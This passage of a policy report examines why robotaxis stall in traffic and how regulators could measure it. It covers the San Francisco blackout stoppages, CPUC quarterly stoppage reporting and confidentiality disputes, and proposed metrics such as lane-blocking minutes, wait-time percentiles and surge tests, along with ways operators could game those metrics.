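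The approval rate can also be misleading. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests even when their confidence is high, which raises the rate. They also resolve most requests, probably the easier ones, before anyone replies, which lowers it. An approval can also be wrong, as the agent's answer about the school bus in Austin showed. Reviewers would have to check a sample of approvals against the footage, and perhaps mix cases with known answers into the requests to test how carefully assistants look.

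### What the company wrote down

Even a perfect replay would show only how strict the stopping threshold was, but internal documents might show why it was that strict. The useful ones would record the penalties engineers assigned to a crash and to a minute of blocked road, who approved those figures, and what alternatives they rejected. A request for more remote assistants that managers refused because of cost would also be informative, particularly if it mentioned blocked streets.

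Company documents could also help separate fear of liability from concern for safety. A company worried about injuries should give full weight to a rear-end crash whoever is at fault, while one worried about lawsuits has a reason to discount crashes that other drivers will be blamed for. If a company set a stricter limit in one state than in a neighboring state with similar streets and cars, the law would be the obvious explanation.

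A Waymo recall filing gives a glimpse of how a planner weighed risks, though it concerns cars that went when they should have stopped. In May 2026 seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, and the company later recalled its fleet. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), which is not a source to rely on alone, quotes the filing. It attributes the problem to the cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the work zone. Outsiders want to separate these two causes, bad weighting and bad recognition, but Waymo did not do so in the filing, even though it has the cars' logs.

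Regulators have some ways to get more information. A company that wants a California deployment permit must describe its safety case and the evidence for it. The DMV can also send companies what Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) calls "Preliminary Information Notices". A company that doesn't answer the department's requests for information risks its permit. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents, but people sue over crashes far more often than over blocked lanes.

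The company records that come to light may underrepresent evidence for the incentive explanation. American courts usually protect a lawyer's confidential advice to a client, including the advice about liability that would support this explanation. Engineers also know that a court may read their emails, so they have good reason to write about safety rather than liability. A file that never mentions lawsuits is therefore only weak evidence that nobody thought about them. A memo in which someone openly accepted blocked streets to reduce legal risk would be much stronger evidence that liability mattered.

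### Obstacles

The share of needless stops can be estimated without certainty about every stop, though Waymo is right that only expert review can settle whether a car needed help. At 15 minutes each, one reviewer could assess all 1,593 stoppage events from the blackout in about 400 hours. A random sample of 400 would take 100 hours and estimate the share of needless stops to within about five percentage points. Two people should review each stop separately, because if they often disagree, the category of "needless" is too vague to measure.

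Confidentiality is harder to overcome. Waymo eventually released the blackout figure of 1,593 stops, but it reserved the right to withhold the same kind of data in its quarterly reports. As a result, the public has a count for the evening of the blackout but none for an ordinary Saturday. The blackout multiplied such stops by about 80 if Waymo's cars normally have 20 in that area on a Saturday, but only by about four if they normally have 400, in which case many of the 1,593 would probably have happened anyway.

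Fear of lawsuits and concern for safety can lead a company to set the same threshold, so logs, replays and approval rates can't show which motive is behind it. Only the company's internal documents, or its response to a change in the law, could show that. A city trying to clear its streets may not need to know, because a charge for blocked lanes works whichever motive applies. The motive matters most to anyone who hopes to reduce stalls by limiting liability for crashes.

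### The incidents, graded

The grades below measure how well public evidence supports an explanation for each incident. "Strong" means the company's own account or the pattern of stops leaves no good alternative explanation. "Moderate" means one other plausible explanation remains, and "weak" means the facts fit several explanations about equally well.

The grading unavoidably favors explanations with public evidence. A server failure visibly strands cars across a city, while a low stopping threshold leaves no public trace. The blame explanation lacks a strong grade partly because companies keep relevant information private.

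| Incident | Explanation it best supports | Strength | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise server failure, June 2022 | System fault | Strong | Why some cars stopped in crosswalks |
| Cruise in North Beach, August 2023 | Lost connection, or a pedestrian and a queue | Weak | Cruise gave two accounts |
| Cruise's recall to keep cars still after crashes, November 2023 | Blame for moving | Moderate | The change was also right on safety grounds |
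| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Slow remote help combined with a cautious rule | Strong | Some stalls began before the surge in requests |
| Waymo's decision to keep that rule | Blame, concern for safety or neglect | Weak | No public document settles the motive |
| Repeated stalls in Culver City, March 2026 | Perception, planning or a map error | Weak | A strict risk limit or poor signal could do the same |
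| Wuhan outage, March 2026 | System fault | Strong | Baidu has not published the cause |
| Ambulance blocked in Austin | Perception and planning | Weak | The car may have recognised the emergency and stopped on purpose |
| Storm stops in Austin | Limits of the operating domain | Weak | The rain limit didn't dictate where the cars stopped |
| Flat batteries, 4 July 2026 | Poor fleet management | Strong | Whether saving money played a part |
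| Robotaxis queued behind a disabled one, 4 July 2026 | Planning limits or a low stopping threshold | Weak | The cars may have taken it for ordinary traffic |
| Waymos passing school buses and entering work zones, 2025–26 | Limits of perception and planning, and against blame as a full account | Moderate | These were wrong moves, and stalls may have other causes |

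## What each explanation implies for measuring robotaxi performance

Almost all public data on robotaxi performance is about crashes, so a car can block a street for an hour and hardly appear in the data unless something hits it. The other measures regulators should use depend on why the cars stall.

### What operators report now

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order of 2021. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), companies must report a crash that causes injury or property damage if the driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. Reports on the worst crashes are due within about a day, and reports on milder ones within five days or by the middle of the next month. NHTSA publishes the reports with some details removed. The order was due to lapse in May 2026 unless NHTSA extended it, so the CPUC authorized its staff to keep collecting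 the reports if the order lapsed.

A stall appears in these reports only if a crash follows. Even then, the order might not cover the crash if a fault had shut down the driving system several minutes before another vehicle hit the car.

Developers use the federal reports to compare themselves with human drivers. Waymo's Safety Impact Data Hub compares the crash rate of its driverless cars with human benchmarks from the areas where they operate, and Waymo (2025) provides the files so researchers can check the results. Changes to the federal order can complicate comparisons over time. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), the company had to adjust its method after a third amendment took effect in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026) reports that the company estimates it has 94% fewer collisions causing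 serious injury, based on more than 220 million driverless miles. This estimate is useful evidence about crashes, but it doesn't measure how often the cars stall.

California's quarterly stoppage reports come closer to measuring stalls. For each stoppage of two minutes or more, operators report the start and end times and what the car blocked. For stoppages of 30 seconds or more, they report only monthly figures for the average length, the median length and the percentage that ended in manual removal. Operators don't have to report the number of these stoppages, but an analyst could estimate it. For example, if 60 cars needed manual removal and that was 3% of the stoppages, there were about 2,000 stoppages.

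The commission therefore already receives nearly everything it needs to add up the minutes for which long stalls block lanes.

### The dispute over publication

Little of this information reaches the public. When the commission adopted the stoppage rules in 2024, companies in its pilot programmes had never claimed confidentiality, so their reports were fully public. But Waymo and Cruise had claimed it for parts of their reports on paid service. According to a note on the CPUC web page where the files are posted, *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, the public versions of the 2022 reports leave out the fields Waymo wanted withheld while the commission reviewed its claims. The 2024 decision did not settle whether the new kinds of data could be kept confidential, because operators had not yet had a chance to make claims about them.

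San Francisco wanted the commission to decide in advance which data fields would be public. At a 2023 workshop, SFCTA (2023) proposed listing them in a "confidentiality matrix", with openness as the default. The city's agencies expected that without one, robotaxi companies would repeat the trade-secret arguments that ride-hailing companies had already litigated for more than a decade.

Axios reported that at a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative Jack Stoddard cited trade secrets and refused to say how many cars had stalled in the December blackout. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but SFMTA replied that the city couldn't find out how long the stops had lasted or how close they were to fire stations and tram lines, because the detailed reports were still confidential. SFMTA asked the state to make operators disclose the number, duration and location of stops to any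 local authority that requests them, and asked the commission to reject confidentiality claims over stops on public roads.

Waymo prefers the existing process, in which a company marks what it wants withheld and gives its reasons. It argued that drawing up a matrix would be slow and unnecessary, and that any matrix should apply only to future reports.

The trade-secret claim is stronger for trip records than for records of stops. A rival with a record of every trip could work out where demand is highest. But anyone walking past can notice a robotaxi stopped in the street, and it's hard to see what a rival would gain from learning that it stood there for 11 minutes. A full list of stops would reveal patterns that scattered sightings don't, such as a junction where the cars keep failing, but a fire department has a good reason to want that information. The time and place of a stop with a passenger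 on board could also point to someone's home, though giving the location only to the nearest block would reduce that privacy risk.

The commission has taken up robotaxi rules again in a new proceeding, R.25-08-013, but its latest proposal does not rule on stoppage data or on the confidentiality of quarterly reports. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on 4 September, would extend public disclosure of operating domains to two more permit programmes. Operators would have to publish a map and the hours, road types, weather and speeds permitted for their cars, and submit updates within one business day of an approved change. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commissioners approve it, and the earliest date for a vote was 8 October 2026.

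Tesla argued that operating domains contain trade secrets. Baker answered that operators can disclose an outline without the underlying technical information. That reasoning could still help San Francisco, because the same could be said of the number, length and location of stops.

The city may meanwhile have lost some leverage. SFMTA had observed that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending. In May 2026, while reviewing Waymo's request to expand, the commission asked how the company handles emergencies, and the two agreed to extend the review to 25 September, according to Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026). The commission approved the expansion, which covers 18 counties, in August.

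### Matching the measure to the cause

If blame and cost make cars stop too readily, regulators should count needless stops as carefully as crashes and charge operators for obstruction. In the earlier example, a blocked lane costs $20 a minute in total, and the operator bears $2 of that. Charging the operator the other $18 would raise the risk at which its cars stop from 2 in a million to 2 in 100,000, the level that suits the city.

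Unlike a flat fine for each needless stop, a charge per minute gives the operator a reason to clear a car that has already stalled, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether each stop was needless. But the charge sets the right threshold only if the operator also bears the full cost of crashes. If the operator expects other drivers to take half the blame, a $10 million crash costs it $5 million. If it then pays the full $200 for a stop, its threshold becomes 4 in 100,000, twice the level that suits the city. Koopman's case for counting every crash, whoever was at fault, therefore matters for this charge too.

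If the cars stall because they can't interpret a scene, the operator can't tell what to fix from the total number of stops. It should record what triggered each one, using codes such as "dark signal", "roadworks", "hand signals" or "emergency scene".

Regulators also need to know how often the cars meet each kind of scene. Suppose two fleets each stall at 1 in 100 work zones. One drives in quiet suburbs and meets a work zone every 10,000 miles, while the other drives downtown and meets one every 1,000 miles. The suburban fleet will stall at a work zone once per million miles and the downtown fleet ten times, even though their software handles work zones equally well.

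Standard tests avoid this problem because every fleet is tested on the same scenes. An examiner could stage or simulate 300 unusual scenes and record both needless stops and moves the car shouldn't have made. Developers shouldn't see the scenes beforehand, since they could tune their software to them. Even with no failures in 300 scenes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 100 (at 95% confidence).

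If robotaxis stall because there are too few remote assistants, the obvious measure is how long cars wait for a reply, but an average can hide the longest waits. Suppose cars send 10,000 requests, of which 9,800 get an answer in six seconds and 200 wait ten minutes. The average wait is about 18 seconds and the median is six. The 95th percentile, the wait that 95% of requests don't exceed, is also six seconds. Of these measures, only the 99th percentile, at ten minutes, shows the long waits.

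Even the 99th percentile can fail to reflect a crisis if it covers too long a period. If a fleet sends a million requests in a month, and 5,000 of them wait ten minutes on one evening, the monthly 99th percentile can still be six seconds. Operators should publish the 95th and 99th percentiles for their worst hour as well as for the month. They should count only requests from cars waiting in a lane, so that quickly answered questions about a dirty cabin don't lower the figures.

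An operator could run a surge test to find the limit of its remote staff before a blackout occurs. It could send them simulated requests at two or three times the usual rate, record when replies start to slow down, and repeat the test as its fleet grows. SFMTA proposes broader preparation through emergency plans that scale with the fleet and joint exercises to test them.

Waymo opposes a required response time for passenger support staff. It argues that staffing and response times change as fleets grow and cars handle more problems without help. The same argument would apply to remote assistance, where a fixed limit could force a company to hire people it soon won't need. The argument is a much weaker objection to publishing response times.

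If lost connections are the main cause, monthly counts of stalls will be a poor guide, because a fleet can go a year without a server failure and then strand a hundred cars in one evening. Regulators would learn more by deliberately cutting a car's connection, once while it is driving and again while it waits for a reply, and timing how long it blocks a lane. Tests on single cars aren't enough, because ten cars on the same street can't all use the one free space at the kerb. A simulation of the whole fleet losing its server at rush hour would show how many cars could find somewhere to stop.

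When a car reaches the limit of its operating domain, stopping may be the right decision, so evaluators should grade it on where it stops.

| Grade | Stopping place |
|---|---|
| 0 | A legal parking space or a clear shoulder |
| 1 | At the kerb but partly in a lane |
| 2 | In a travel lane, bus lane or bike lane |
| 3 | Across a junction, crosswalk or tram track, or in the way of an emergency crew |

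The commission's form already records most of these details for long stops. A fair grade would also depend on the best place the car could have reached, as Smith's expected condition does.

### Two fleets with the same number of stoppage events

The choice of measure can change which operator looks better. Imagine two fleets that each drive a million miles and have 50 stoppages of two minutes or more. Fleet A has cautious cars and plenty of remote assistants. Its stoppages last three minutes each, and 40 of them are at the kerb, clear of traffic. Fleet B has less cautious cars and too few assistants. Its stoppages are all in a travel lane, and 45 last three minutes while five last 45 minutes.

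Fleet A's cars ask for help more often, so they also have 400 shorter stalls, each a 90-second stop in a lane, compared with only 40 for Fleet B's.

| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B | Better fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppage events of two minutes or more | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Median length of those events | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | Neither |
| Lane-blocking minutes in those events | 30 | 360 | A |
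| Lane-blocking minutes including shorter stalls | 630 | 420 | B |

The two fleets have the same official count, but Fleet B's long stalls block lanes for 12 times as many minutes as Fleet A's. At $20 a minute, Fleet B's long stalls cost the city $7,200 and Fleet A's cost $600. When the 90-second stalls are included, Fleet A costs the city more because it has so many of them.

The monthly averages that operators give the commission would not reveal this. The average stop of 30 seconds or more lasts 1.7 minutes for Fleet A and 4.7 minutes for Fleet B. Fleet A looks better because hundreds of short stops pull its average down, so an operator could improve this figure by having more short stalls.

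Total stalled minutes are also an imperfect measure. A fire chief might prefer Fleet A, because a 90-second stall can delay an ambulance by at most 90 seconds, while a 45-minute stall could delay it much longer. Operators should separately report their longest stalls and how many minutes their cars blocked emergency crews or public transport.

### How the measures can backfire

An operator could avoid the two-minute threshold by nudging its cars forward. Under the commission's definition, a stoppage event ends when the car moves, so a car that creeps a metre after 115 seconds could start a new event. A ten-minute stall would become five or six shorter ones, none of which needs an individual report. Another passage in the same decision measures the time until the car continues its journey or leaves operation. The commission could prevent this splitting by making clear that the second wording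 applies. Counting every lane-blocking minute, with no minimum length, would also remove the advantage. There is no public evidence that any operator splits stalls this way.

The reports also cover only stops during passenger service. So an operator that suspends rides in an emergency, as it should, may not have to report cars that stall on the way back to the depot. In the San Francisco blackout, complaints peaked after Waymo suspended its service.

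An operator can also lower its stall rate by no longer serving hard streets. Suppose a fleet drives 800,000 miles on easy streets with 8 stalls, and 200,000 miles on hard streets with 42. Its rate is 50 stalls per million miles. If it stops serving the hard streets, the rate falls to 10, although the cars have not improved and the people who live on those streets have lost a taxi service.

Operators can make such changes quickly. Waymo withdrew from freeways within days in November 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The withdrawal may even have raised its stall rate per mile, since freeways have no junctions where cars can get stuck. To make changes in territory visible, operators should publish separate stall rates for each type of road and a map of where they actually drive. A map of the approved area isn't enough, because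 Waymo's new permits cover territory that it plans to enter only gradually.

The other measures have weaknesses too. An operator that knows when a surge test will happen can bring in extra assistants for the day, so the tests should be unannounced. An operator can also record "ordinary traffic" as the trigger when its own software was to blame, unless an outsider checks a sample. If regulators punish poor stopping places, an operator may have a damaged car drive to the kerb when staying put would be safer.

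Penalizing stops alone would have the most dangerous side effect. A developer could reduce its penalties by raising the stopping threshold above the level that suits the city, and its cars would then drive through situations where they should have waited. Most of these decisions would not cause a crash, so the crash figures might not show the change for years.

### Reporting both errors together

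Regulators should therefore publish figures for needless stops and wrongful moves together, for the same cars, miles and months. Suppose that, of the two invented fleets, Fleet A makes one wrongful move per million miles, such as driving into a closed work zone, and the less cautious Fleet B makes three. If each wrongful move has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 million crash, its expected cost is $10,000. With blocked lanes included, Fleet A costs the public $22,600 per million miles and Fleet B costs $38,400, so Fleet A is better overall, even though Fleet B costs less when only blocked lanes are counted.

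If a wrongful move costs $1,000 on average, however, the totals are $13,600 for Fleet A and $11,400 for Fleet B. The ranking changes at $2,100, and nobody knows the true average that precisely. A single weighted score would hide this uncertainty, so it's better to publish the two rates separately and let readers apply their own weights.

Wrongful moves are harder to count than stops. Crashes are too rare to serve as the only measure, and many dangerous moves don't cause one. A California Legislature bill analysis mentions new state requirements to report hard braking. These reports could reveal some near misses, although cars also brake hard because of other people's mistakes. Police notices will add some violations to the count.

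Small counts can also be misleading. If two equally good fleets have four wrongful moves between them, chance will split them three to one or four to none 10 times out of 16. Three wrongful moves by Fleet B to Fleet A's one would be very weak evidence that Fleet B is worse. After ten times as many miles, a split of 30 to 10 would be hard to explain by chance.

### The developers' objections

Early on, Cruise objected to monthly reports, telling the commission that they would force it to hire people and divert staff from improving its service. The commission settled on quarterly reports. Waymo has since asked that companies with at least three years of driverless service report yearly.

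Having experts review every stop would be expensive enough to justify reviewing only a sample. Publishing lane-blocking minutes should add little cost, since operators already record when each long stop began and ended. Yearly reports would save some work, but the public might not hear about a problem that began in January until a year later.

The trade-secret objection is stronger for triggers and waiting times than for the length of a stop, because triggers and waiting times reveal more about a company's software and staffing. Waymo also warned that it might be unable to keep its passenger safety plan public if the commission demanded much more detail about the company's internal operations. That would be a real loss. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent reviewer see the detailed records and publish only the totals.

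The developers' best objection is that people misread raw counts. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536, or about 94%, of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. Waymo claims to reduce serious-injury collisions by the same percentage. Both figures can be right, because Waymo probably drives most of the state's driverless miles, and the raw count includes minor crashes and crashes that other drivers caused.

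Rapid growth makes raw counts even less useful. Driverless passenger mileage in California averaged under 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022 and passed two million in the spring of 2024. The number of stalls would have risen sharply over that period even if the cars had become much better at avoiding them.

Before the commission adopted its stoppage rules, Waymo and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association warned that stoppage figures could be misread. The commission called the concern premature and said it could decide later how much to publish and in what form. Withholding the figures doesn't prevent misunderstanding, because people then judge a fleet by videos of its worst stalls. Publishing rates per mile and per difficult scene would be better.

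No good human benchmark exists for stalls. Human taxi drivers also double-park and block junctions, but nobody records how many minutes they do so per million miles. Even reliable stall rates would therefore let people compare robotaxi operators only with one another, not with the drivers they replace. A city could start to collect the missing data by filming a sample of junctions and timing how long each vehicle blocks them, whether or not it has a driver.
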